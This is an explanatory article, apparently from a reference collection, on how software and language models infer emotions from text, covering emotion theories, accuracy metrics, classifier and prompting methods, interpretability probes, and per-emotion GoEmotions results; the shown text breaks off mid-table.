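# Emotion recognition from text: how language models infer feelings from messages, how often they are wrong, and how the inferences can be misused

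## What it means to recognise an emotion in text

Emotion recognition from text is the use of software to assign an emotion to a piece of writing, such as a complaint to a shop, a forum comment or a message to a chatbot. The output may be a word such as "anger", a set of scores, or an inference that isn't shown, as when a chatbot softens its reply to someone who sounds upset. Companies use such software to track how customers feel about their products, and public health researchers use it to study loneliness and depression across large populations.

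Emotion recognition from text grew out of affective computing, which the computer scientist Rosalind Picard named in a 1995 paper and set out in a 1997 book. Picard described the aim as "giving emotional abilities to computers" (quoted in Mohammad, 2021, *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*). Much of affective computing deals with faces, voices and bodily signals. Work on text owes as much to opinion mining, in which researchers in the early 2000s wrote programs to decide whether a product or film review was favourable. In 2007 Carlo Strapparava and Rada Mihalcea published the first benchmark for emotions in text, a set of news headlines, and researchers moved towards finer distinctions than favourable or unfavourable. By 2025, a competition covering more than 30 languages drew over 700 participants (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025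 Task 11*).

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

An invented message from a customer to an online shop reads, "Third replacement, same fault. I feel stupid for ordering again, but thanks anyway." The emotion that software should find in it depends on whose emotion is meant, and at what stage.

The customer felt something on opening the third parcel, perhaps fury. This is the felt emotion. The message conveys something milder, a mixture of embarrassment and weary politeness, and this is the expressed emotion. The support agent who opens the message forms a view of the customer's state, say mild irritation. That view is the perceived emotion. The three can coincide, but nothing guarantees it. People hide feelings and soften them for an audience, and readers guess wrong. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, trace the same path for social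 media posts, from an event to the author's experience of it, then to the post, then to the reader's interpretation. Information can drop out when the author writes and again when the reader reads. (The agent's own reaction to the message, perhaps guilt, is a separate matter, though some researchers study that too.)

Most datasets record perceived emotion, whatever instructions the annotators (the people who label the text) receive. For *GoEmotions*, a widely used collection of labelled Reddit comments, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to identify the emotions the writer expressed. But the annotators saw only the comment, without its author or the forum it came from, so their labels record a stranger's reading. Muhammad and colleagues explicitly define their target as the emotion that most people would believe the speaker might have felt.

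One practical reason for this choice is that strangers are cheaper than writers to recruit in large numbers. Another is that strangers agree with each other more when they label from the reader's perspective than from the writer's. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), which describes a corpus of labelled headlines, attributes this finding to Buechel and Hahn (2017), who collected both kinds of label in *EmoBank*. Such agreement is useful for training software, but it is weak evidence about the writer, since readers can all misread a text in the same way.

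Mohammad argues that such systems "should not claim to determine one's emotional state". At best they capture what a person is trying to convey or what an observer perceives, and they often get that wrong too. He still sees some value in emotion recognition. He thinks language is better evidence about the mind than facial expressions are, and he compares emotion recognition to machine translation, which produces useful results without any understanding of what the user really wants. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited because emotions are more private than the texts people paste into a translator.

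### Sentiment is coarser than emotion

Sentiment is the general tone of a text, which can be positive, negative, neutral or, in some schemes, ambiguous. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 154 papers, found broad consensus that sentiment analysis identifies a positive or negative attitude, while emotion analysis looks for specific states such as anger or joy. The attitude usually has a target, such as the phone a reviewer likes or dislikes. A closely related task, stance detection, identifies whether someone favours a policy or a party.

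A company counting good and bad reviews may need only sentiment. Sentiment is less useful for understanding the message from the customer with the third faulty replacement, which opens with a complaint and closes with thanks. A single sentiment label must discard one of them. A "negative" label would also not distinguish a customer who is disappointed in the product from one who feels foolish for having trusted it, and a considerate reply would treat them differently.

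### Categories, dimensions and long lists

Software that goes beyond sentiment needs a vocabulary of emotions, and psychology offers several that conflict.

The most popular approach starts from a handful of basic emotions. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, discusses anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise as distinct states that evolved to deal with recurring problems. They start quickly and involuntarily, and they last briefly. Each is a family of related states, so irritation and rage can both belong to anger. Ekman thinks many ordinary emotion words name variations within a family. Robert Plutchik proposed eight primary emotions, adding trust and anticipation, and arranged them in a wheel with the most intense forms at the centre. In the survey by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, Ekman's scheme was the most common and Plutchik's came second.

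A short list of emotions suits machine learning because annotators can work through it quickly and each label gets many examples. But Ekman's strongest evidence for such a list came from facial expressions rather than text, and even there he called the case for surprise less firm. Mohammad writes that critics have since discredited or cast doubt on many tenets of the theory, including the fixed link between emotions and faces. He still defends labels such as joy and fear for text because people use these words to talk about their emotions. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues object that the categories are too coarse, because guilt and loneliness both fall under sadness but mean very different things.

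Dimensional models describe emotions by their positions along a few axes instead of sorting them into a list of categories. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, placed emotion words around a circle with two axes, which later researchers usually call valence (from displeasure to pleasure) and arousal (from sleepiness to high activation). He asked 36 students to sort 28 words into eight categories and used their choices to compute each word's position. "Happy" was at 7.8 degrees, close to pure pleasure, and "astonished" was at 69.8 degrees, much nearer to pure arousal. The students often put the same word in different categories. Russell inferred that emotion words have no sharp boundaries and suggested treating each as a fuzzy set, to which a feeling can belong to any degree between 0 and 1.

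A map handles gradual differences well, and annotators do not have to choose between near-synonyms. But it does not record the kind of emotion. "Afraid" and "angry" sit close together on Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Some researchers therefore add a third axis, dominance, which measures how far a person feels in control, and EmoBank uses all three. Russell's 28 words also do not include disappointment, disapproval or embarrassment. Software using his two axes might score the customer's message as fairly unpleasant and moderate in arousal. Those scores would be reasonable, but they would leave out feeling stupid.

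The third approach is to use a long list of emotions. GoEmotions has 27 (12 positive, 11 negative and 4 ambiguous, such as surprise), plus neutral. Demszky and colleagues knew of no research establishing the principal categories for text, so they borrowed candidates from studies of video and speech, then adjusted the list after trials with annotators, adding disappointment among others. To test whether the labels were distinct, they looked for patterns of judgement that recurred across randomly split groups of ratings, and found 27 statistically significant dimensions. This is good evidence that annotators do not treat the labels as interchangeable, though they could still disagree a great deal about any particular comment. Some labels are also close in meaning by design, such as annoyance, whose definition begins with "mild anger".

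In appraisal theory, which fewer computer scientists have taken up, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, including whether it was pleasant, who was responsible and whether anything could be done. This explains why, after receiving the same faulty replacement, one customer might blame the shop and get angry while another might blame herself for ordering again and feel embarrassed.

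### Disappointment, disapproval and embarrassment

These three labels make good test cases because all are negative and appear in ordinary complaints, and none is on Ekman's list of six. Demszky and colleagues defined them for their annotators, grouped them under Ekman's headings for a simpler version of the task, and calculated which words were most strongly associated with each.

| Label | Definition given to annotators | Ekman-style group | Strongly associated words |
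|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | "Sadness or displeasure caused by the nonfulfillment of one's hopes or expectations" | Sadness | disappointing, disappointed, bad |
| Disapproval | "Having or expressing an unfavorable opinion" | Anger | not, don't, disagree |
| Embarrassment | "Self-consciousness, shame, or awkwardness" | Sadness | embarrassing, shame, awkward |

Disappointment depends on an earlier hope that the text may never mention. One of the published examples is a comment about trying to send something to a friend, only for somebody to knock it away. The comment contains no emotion word, so a reader has to infer what the writer wanted in order to label it.

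Disapproval differs from the other labels because its definition mentions an opinion but no feeling. A customer who writes "The return period should be thirty days, not fourteen" disapproves of a policy but may be calm. The words most associated with the label express negation and disagreement, and would suit a stance detector equally well. The instructions shown to annotators also listed disapproval as an example of an emotion that people generally express towards something, in contrast to an intrinsic feeling like joy, though they warned that the division was not clear-cut. Ekman wanted to keep emotions separate from attitudes. Disapproval's place among the emotions is also unsettled. GoEmotions groups it with anger, while Plutchik's wheel puts it between surprise and sadness. A high disapproval score is therefore better read as a sign that someone objects to something than as a sign that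 they are upset.

Embarrassment concerns the writer's own standing. Psychologists often class it with shame, guilt and pride as a self-conscious emotion, and Ekman mentions it only as a possible basic emotion. People have an obvious motive for leaving it out of what they write.

All three could apply to the invented message. Readers may see disappointment in "Third replacement, same fault" if they think the customer hoped this one would work, or disapproval or annoyance if they take it as a complaint about the shop. "I feel stupid" is a fairly plain statement of embarrassment, but in the GoEmotions data "stupid" is among the words most strongly associated with annoyance, probably because people on Reddit apply it more often to others than to themselves. A program that relied heavily on single words could therefore miss the embarrassment. The association between "thanks" and gratitude is one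 of the strongest in the dataset, but "thanks anyway" may be mere courtesy, or sarcasm. If the software uses Ekman's groups, it counts gratitude as joy, so it could label this message as joy.

So one careful reader might choose disappointment and embarrassment, and another only annoyance. A third might take the last words literally and add gratitude. It is hard to call any of them wrong from the text alone.

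### How to measure accuracy

Researchers test emotion software by comparing its labels with labels that people gave the same texts. In an invented example, annotators read 1,000 customer messages and mark 50 as embarrassed, while a program marks 40 of the 1,000 as embarrassed.

| | Annotators chose embarrassment | Annotators did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program assigned embarrassment | 20 | 20 | 40 |
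| Program did not | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The program and the annotators agree on 950 messages, so the simple accuracy is 95%. A program that never assigned embarrassment to any message would also score 95%. For rare emotions, researchers need measures that leave out messages both the program and the annotators judged not to express the emotion.

Precision is the share of the program's "embarrassed" labels that are right, here 20 out of 40, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the messages the annotators labelled embarrassed that the program finds, here 20 out of 50, or 0.40. A program can raise one while lowering the other. If it labelled every message embarrassed, its recall would be 1 but its precision would be only 0.05.

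The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.44

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. If the same program scored 0.90 on gratitude and 0.44 on embarrassment, and had no other labels, its macro F1 would be (0.90 + 0.44) ÷ 2 = 0.67, even if grateful messages outnumbered embarrassed ones ten to one. The average can still hide a very low score on one emotion, so the scores for individual emotions also matter. If the annotators were strangers to the writers, all these scores measure how well the program predicts perceived emotion, and a program could reach an F1 of 1 and still be wrong about what the customers felt.

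Cohen's kappa serves a different purpose. It measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce, and researchers mostly use it to compare one human annotator with another. Take the same table, but let the rows and columns stand for two people, one of whom chose embarrassment 40 times and the other 50. They agree on 95% of messages. If each had scattered those labels at random, they would both have said yes to 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2% of messages and both said no to 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2%, for a chance agreement of 91.4%. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible above chance:

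kappa = (0.950 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people in this example agreed on 95% of the messages, but of the 70 that at least one of them read as embarrassed, both read only 20 that way.

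## How software gets from a message to an emotion

The program that marked 40 customers as embarrassed in that example could have looked up words in a list, applied a trained classifier, asked a language model, or examined the numbers inside one. These methods make different mistakes, and the message about the third faulty replacement shows some of them.

### Word lists and patterns

The simplest method needs only a dictionary that links words to emotions. The program splits a message into words, looks each one up, adds the scores for each emotion and returns the emotion with the highest total.

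The word associations that Demszky and colleagues published for GoEmotions can serve as a makeshift dictionary. For each emotion, they calculated how much more common each word was in comments with that label than in other comments, and they treated scores above 3 as highly significant. "Thanks" scores 75 for gratitude, and "for" scores 24, presumably because people write "thanks for". "Stupid" scores 13 for annoyance. No other word in the customer's message is among the five they list for any emotion. The program would therefore total 99 for gratitude, 13 for annoyance, and zero for embarrassment and disappointment, and report that the customer is grateful.

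Those scores measure statistical association, not strength of feeling, and nobody designed them to be added together. Even a better dictionary would have the same difficulty, because the embarrassment comes from the combination "I feel stupid", and the disappointment comes from a third item having the same fault as the others.

Pattern matching looks for combinations of words. A developer could write a rule that assigns embarrassment to any message containing "I feel stupid" or "I feel like an idiot", which would catch the customer's message. Such rules run quickly and need little computing power, and anyone can check why a message matched. However, somebody has to think of each phrasing in advance, and a carelessly written rule will also match "I feel stupidly happy". Negation is also a problem. In the GoEmotions data, "not" and "don't" are among the words most strongly associated with both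 approval and disapproval, so counting them does little to separate the two. Developers still use patterns, for example to spot frustrated users of the coding tool Claude Code, as discussed in the section on customer service.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

A classifier learns its rules from labelled examples. Developers usually start with a model already trained on general text, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on messages labelled with emotions.

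The model converts the message into a vector, h, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The vector depends on the order of the words as well as on which words appear, so "stupid" after "I feel" can have a different effect from "stupid" after "your policy is". For each label k, a final layer then calculates a score and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

pₖ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−zₖ))

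Here wₖ is a list of weights for that label and bₖ is a constant. The second formula is the sigmoid function. Each label has its own sigmoid, so the results don't have to add up to 1, and a message can score highly for several emotions or for none.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

Here yₖ is 1 if the annotators gave the message label k, and 0 if they did not. Suppose they chose embarrassment for the customer's message and the classifier gives that label 0.22. The label then adds −log 0.22, or about 1.51, to the penalty. If the classifier had given it 0.90, the label would have added only about 0.11. Fine-tuning changes the weights throughout BERT and in the final layer to make confident mistakes rarer.

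Demszky and colleagues trained their classifier this way and found that more than four passes through the data made it fit the training comments too closely. Before training, they removed every label that only one annotator had chosen. This reduced noise, but it also discarded emotions that only one careful reader had noticed, such as embarrassment in a comment.

The output is still a set of numbers, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the software assigns a label. Suppose the classifier gives the customer's message 0.81 for gratitude, 0.46 for annoyance, 0.34 for disappointment and 0.22 for embarrassment. At a threshold of 0.5, the software labels the message only with gratitude. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds annoyance and disappointment, and lowering it to 0.2 adds embarrassment.

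The same choice affects accuracy over many messages. The table covers the 1,000 invented messages used earlier, 50 of which the annotators marked as embarrassed, under the assumption that the program was a classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

| Threshold | Messages labelled embarrassed | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
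| 0.2 | 140 | 35 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Lowering the threshold can only add to the messages flagged, so recall never falls. Precision usually falls, because the added messages have weaker scores. The right threshold depends on how the flagged messages are used. A shop that automatically sends an apology to everyone flagged might want high precision, while false alarms matter less if a human reviews the messages. Developers can also set a different threshold for each emotion. The GoEmotions classifier had higher recall than precision, averaging 0.63 and 0.40 across the labels.

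Classifiers also cannot return an emotion that is missing from their list, and they tend to mistake rare emotions for similar common ones, such as nervousness for fear. They can do badly on unfamiliar kinds of writing. As a partial remedy, Demszky and colleagues tried training on GoEmotions first and then on examples from the new source. This worked better than training on the new examples alone when there were 100 to 1,000 of them, but only about equally well when most of the new dataset was available.

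### Prompted language models

A large language model can infer the emotion in a message without being trained specifically for that task. The developer gives the model an instruction and the message. The model then generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. The software then has to turn that answer into a label.

If the instruction asks only for the customer's emotion, the model might answer "exasperated" or "resigned". Both are sensible readings, but neither is a GoEmotions label, so a program that accepts only those labels must convert the answer to the nearest one or discard it. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, found that 19–49% of small models' answers matched no GoEmotions label when the prompt did not list the labels.

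If the developer supplies the list and asks for one label, the model might return "disappointment". A single label is easier to use, but it leaves out the embarrassment. Asking for every label that applies could bring it back. Some apparent failures to recognise emotion therefore result from how the question was asked.

Developers may also want a score for each emotion. Pajón-Sanmartín, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models*, tried one prompt that asked for percentages. But the model generates these percentages as text, like the rest of its answer, and emotions it rates at 70% may not be present 70% of the time. Developers can instead compare the probabilities that the model calculates for each allowed label as its next word. This guarantees an answer from the list but requires access to those probabilities.

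Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt can help, depending on which ones. People often pick examples that resemble the message in meaning. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Recognition via In-Context Learning*, argue that this can mislead the model, because two texts about the same subject may express different emotions. For the customer's message, a complaint about a second leaking kettle might be labelled "anger" and make the model more likely to give that answer. A message from someone who had fallen for the same trick twice, labelled "embarrassment", would be more useful, even though it has nothing to do with shopping.

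Ren and colleagues therefore used a separate emotion classifier to find examples with a similar emotional profile. They gave each example several weighted labels instead of one, and prompted the language model to consider the most likely emotions first. Across four datasets and five models, this worked better than the usual way of choosing examples. But the method depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier detects only gratitude in the customer's message, it will retrieve examples that express gratitude.

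Earlier turns of the conversation can clarify an ambiguous message. If the support agent had just refused a refund, "thanks anyway" is probably courtesy. If the agent had promised to test this replacement by hand, the customer had reason to expect it to work, and "disappointment" becomes more plausible. Pajón-Sanmartín and colleagues describe an earlier system of theirs that put the whole conversation in the prompt and indicated which part to analyse. However, software may give the context too much weight and label a customer's neutral message on Tuesday as angry because she was angry on Monday.

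Prompting a language model does not clearly beat fine-tuning a classifier. In tests by Pajón-Sanmartín and colleagues with six emotions, the best fine-tuned model scored above 70%, while prompted models were right about half the time. The prompted models reached 80% when they only had to separate two groups of emotions. However, they were GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Sensitivity to wording may be a more lasting problem. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main unresolved issues in using such models to measure human psychology.

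### Linear probes

The fourth method ignores the model's answer and looks at its internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a vector, known as an activation or hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors:

ŷ = Wᵀx + b

Here x is the activation at one layer and one token, W contains a column of weights for each emotion, and ŷ contains the resulting scores. The probe resembles the final layer of a fine-tuned classifier, except that training changes only W and b, not the language model. If the probe predicts emotions well in texts it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about emotion in a fairly accessible form.

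Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, trained probes on ten models from five families. The texts were short descriptions of events, and the writers had chosen labels for their own emotions from 13 options. In all ten models, probe accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle. In the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, it peaked by layer 10 of 16. Using the writers' own labels is unusual and welcome, but the researchers analysed only the texts for which the model had given the same label as the writer. The results therefore concern how models reach matching answers and cannot show how often models correctly infer what writers feel.

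A probe sometimes identifies emotions more accurately than the model does when asked. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) compared the two methods on a choice between six emotions and neutral. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the right label 51% of the time when asked, while a probe on its final layer was right 72% of the time. The small model's activations therefore contained a good deal of information that its answers did not reflect. For the much larger Qwen3-8B, the gap almost disappeared, with figures of 79% and 81%. Two details weaken the comparison. The probes had two layers, so they could pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. The "right" labels also came from another model, Qwen3-32B, so the percentages measure agreement with that model.

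Probes are of little use to most companies because they require access to a model's activations, which providers of closed models seldom allow. Like any classifier, they also need labelled data, and they reproduce errors in the labels. They are mainly useful in research, because they can detect information about emotion even when nobody has asked the model for a label.

### Inference without a stored label

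Suppose the customer had sent her message to a chatbot, and it replied, "You did nothing wrong by ordering again. Let's get you a refund." The reply addresses her embarrassment, but the chatbot's operator may have no database field for emotions, and the model may never have generated the word "embarrassed". A model can respond this way without a separate step that names the emotion, because each word of its reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including signs of mood, and training has made some replies more likely after an unhappy message than after a cheerful one.

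Zhang and Zhong looked for traces of the user's emotion in two models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, as the models wrote replies. They took activations from different points in each reply and trained a probe to predict the emotion of the user's original message. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, and joy and surprise faded sooner. The probe may have partly relied on the content of the reply, since a reply full of reassurance suggests that the user was upset. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the models stored the user's mood separately from the reply.

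The operator can change the tone of a model's replies with one sentence in its instructions. By default, Qwen3-4B answered 56% of sad messages in a sad tone, as judged by the larger Qwen model. When the instructions described it as very emotional, that rose to 95%. But it also used a sad tone more often with people who were not sad, and the share of its sad replies that went to sad messages fell from 50% to 15%. A sympathetic reply is therefore weak evidence that the model has correctly identified the user's emotion.

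An auditor would have no label to inspect, so they would have to test such a system from the outside. One way is to send pairs of messages that make the same request in different moods and compare the replies.

### Whether the representations affect the output

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To show that emotion representations affect a model's output, researchers have to change them and see whether the output changes.

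Tak and colleagues used activation patching to test which layers affect the emotion a model names. They ran a model on two texts with different emotions, copied activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model now named the first text's emotion. They copied activations from five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token before the answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying activations from early layers had no effect, but from about layer 10 onward it usually transferred the emotion.

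Success in the late layers is unsurprising, because by then the hidden state contains nearly everything that determines the answer. The more informative test copied only the output of the attention units, which move information between tokens. This worked around layers 9 to 11 and failed elsewhere. Layer 9 is also the first where attention from the last token went mainly to emotionally important words. A few middle layers probably collect emotional information from across the text and move it to the last token, where the model produces its answer. The other models showed a similar pattern, although the exact layers differed.

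Tak and colleagues also tested whether these representations follow appraisal theory. The writers had rated their experiences on 23 appraisals, including how pleasant the event was and how far someone else was responsible. The researchers trained a probe for each appraisal, took the part of its direction that it did not share with the others, and added this to the model's activations:

x ← x + βz ÷ ‖z‖

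Here z is the direction and β sets the strength of the change. At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, strengthening the appraisal that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it produced more "guilt". The same changes gave results that made no sense in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. The detailed appraisal tests used only this small model, and the researchers caution that appraisals in it may accompany emotions without causing them.

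Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They found the main directions along which the models' activations varied across neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. The first direction resembled the valence axis of Russell's circle. They then tested these directions on eight datasets of human writing, including Reddit comments, Hindi stories and old German plays. Probes predicted the emotion with an average accuracy of about 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model and whether the text was in English. This is better than chance but too low to rely on when judging a single message.

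In a causal test, the researchers trained a small module to shift the activations towards a chosen emotion while disturbing the meaning as little as possible, and then asked the model what emotion the unchanged text expressed. For English texts, Llama 3.1 8B named the chosen emotion 9% of the time before the shift and 83% after it. After the shift, the rate was highest for sadness (99%, up from 22%) and lowest for anger (58%, up from 21%). Because they trained the module to produce these answers, the result shows that such directions can control a model's judgement, but not that the model normally relies on them.

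Tak and colleagues found the critical operations in the middle layers, while Reichman and colleagues found neurons that distinguished between emotions throughout Llama 3.1 8B (on average, about 75% of the neurons in each layer). Both findings can be right, because information about emotion may be readable in many layers even if only a few layers move it to where the model forms its answer.

### The user's emotion and the model's

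All these experiments test how a model interprets someone else's text. Li and colleagues warn against conflating this with the separate question of whether a model has anything like emotions of its own. The two are easy to confuse because the same kind of representation can appear in both.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character experiencing that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one "emotion vector" per word. They then removed patterns unrelated to emotion and measured how strongly each vector was present in other texts.

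To separate the user's emotion from the tone of the reply, the researchers wrote eight messages in which the two should differ, such as one from a user who dismisses weeks of chest pain. The emotion vectors at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those at the last token before the reply. The vectors just before the reply also predicted its emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (0.59). In all eight cases, the "loving" vector rose before the reply began, whatever the user had expressed, which suggests that the model prepares a caring answer by default.

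The researchers also tested dialogues in which they varied each speaker's emotion independently. They found one set of representations for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. Neither set was specific to the user or to Claude, and nearly the same ones appeared in conversations between two invented people. The researchers also looked for a signal that continuously tracks a speaker's emotional state, but found no convincing one. The model seems to retrieve emotional information from earlier in the conversation when it is relevant.

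Emotion vectors also influence what Claude does. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to calculate a chess-style rating for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. This is good evidence that the vectors affect Claude's stated preferences, but it does not show that the model uses them to work out how a user feels.

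Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they do not imply subjective experience. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) finds only partial support even for the functional claim, partly because the vectors are discrete and consistent, whereas the brain signatures of human emotions vary.

The vectors could also mislead a program that used them to monitor users' emotions. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activation of the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, even while the model was still processing the user's own words. The vector reflected the danger of the situation, so a program that treated it as a reading of the user's mood would have reported terror when the user had expressed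 relief.

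## How accurate the labels are, emotion by emotion

Emotion recognition is much more accurate for some emotions than for others. A classifier that finds nearly all the gratitude in a set of comments may find only half the disappointment and none of the grief. The GoEmotions dataset is the best evidence for this because it has separate results for 27 emotions and researchers still test new models on it.

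### The making of GoEmotions

Demszky and colleagues started with English Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019. They removed adult content and comments that were offensive towards particular groups, but kept milder swearing because it often conveys negative emotion. They kept only comments of 3 to 30 tokens, so the dataset contains no long messages like the complaints that companies receive.

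To stop a few common emotions from dominating, GoEmotions trained a trial model on about 2,200 labelled comments, used it to guess the emotions in the rest, and removed some of the comments with the most common ones. It also limited the number of comments from any one forum, then drew a random sample for labelling from the remaining 315,000 comments in 482 forums. This balancing increased the share of rarer emotions, so the proportions don't match those on Reddit or in a company's inbox. Precision depends partly on these proportions, so a classifier's precision on GoEmotions may not hold elsewhere.

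The list of labels also favours emotions that people can recognise. Demszky and colleagues considered 56 emotions and dropped those that annotators seldom chose, found hard to detect in text, or could not agree on because they were too similar to others. They dropped boredom and calmness, for example. The scores for the remaining 27 therefore probably overstate how well software would recognise emotions in general.

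The 82 annotators were all native English speakers from India. Three of them labelled each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. They saw only the comment and could choose several emotions, but only ones they felt reasonably confident about. If they were unsure, they chose "neutral". Most comments (83%) ended up with one label. At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

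### The scores from 2020

Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 80% of the data and tested it on a separate 10%. BERT is old now, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but later models have trouble with many of the same emotions. The table shows the results for the three main cases, along with gratitude, which scored highest, and grief, which scored lowest. For each label, it also shows the kappa between two annotators and the most strongly associated word, with the same association score used earlier for the makeshift dictionary.

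| Emotion | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa | Strongest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 | thanks (75) |
| Embarrassment | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.22 | embarrassing (12) |
| Disapproval | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | not (16) |
| Disappointment | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.18 | disappointing (11) |
| Grief | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | died (6) |
| Macro average, all 28 labels | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.46 | | |

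A precision of 0.19 means that if the classifier flags 100 messages as disappointed, annotators gave that label to about 19 of them. With a recall of 0.52, those 19 are about half of the roughly 37 messages labeled disappointed, and the classifier would miss the other 18. If a shop sent an apology to everyone flagged, about four out of five apologies would go to customers whose messages the annotators had not labeled disappointed.

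Some of those 81 flags may still be reasonable, since a message counts as not expressing disappointment if only one of three readers saw disappointment in it.

### Why some emotions score higher

Emotions with their own vocabulary tend to score well. After gratitude, the highest F1 scores were for amusement (0.80) and love (0.78), whose most strongly associated words are "lol" and "love". Disappointment has its own adjective too, but people often express it without that word, and other words associated with it, such as "bad" and "unfortunately", fit many kinds of complaint.

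Newer models also do better when obvious words express the emotion. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to label 2,000 GoEmotions comments. They scored each emotion's "lexical transparency" by how close the label's name is in meaning to the comments that carry it, and by how many of those comments contain a word that an emotion dictionary links to it. Disapproval was among the five least transparent emotions. The models tended to match the annotators better on more transparent emotions, but the correlation across the 28 labels was 0.51, which leaves much of the variation to other factors.

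Gratitude is much harder to recognise when the obvious words are missing. Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, tested seven language models on 1,000 short scenes that avoid emotion words. In each scene, one event pleases one person and upsets another, and the model must choose an emotion for each person from a list of five. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, but it recognised only 36% of the gratitude and usually labelled the rest as relief. Part of the gap between this result and BERT's 95% must come from the change of task, since the scenes describe characters, while the Reddit comments express their writers' own thanks.

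Rarity also affects accuracy. Among the GoEmotions training comments with exactly one label, Iyer and colleagues counted 12,823 for neutral but only 88 for relief and 39 for grief. With so few examples, a classifier can keep its training penalty low by hardly ever assigning the label. In the test set, BERT found none of the grief comments and only 9% of the relief comments, although half of its "relief" labels were right. But common emotions can also score badly. Annoyance, one of the more frequent labels, has an F1 of only 0.34, while fear, which is less frequent, reaches 0.60.

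Annotators agree more about fear (a kappa of 0.39) than about annoyance (0.19), which probably explains part of that difference. If two readers of the same comment seldom both see annoyance in it, the label depends partly on who read it, and no classifier can work that out from the words. Kappa does not set a strict ceiling on F1, though, because it compares individual annotators, whereas a label in the test set needs the support of at least two. Agreement is also linked to vocabulary, since "thanks" is easy for both annotators and software to interpret.

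Finally, labels overlap, and BERT tended to mistake rare emotions for similar common ones. The annotators' ratings for anger and annoyance also tended to rise and fall together, as did those for joy and excitement.

### What merging labels gains and loses

Models score higher when they have fewer labels to choose from. When Demszky and colleagues merged the labels into six Ekman-style groups plus neutral, BERT's macro F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.64. With only four labels (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral), it reached 0.69.

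| Merged label | Original labels | Average F1 of the original labels | F1 of the merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | All 12 positive emotions | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Sadness | Sadness, disappointment, embarrassment, grief, remorse | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Anger | Anger, annoyance, disapproval | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Disgust | Disgust | 0.45 | 0.53 |

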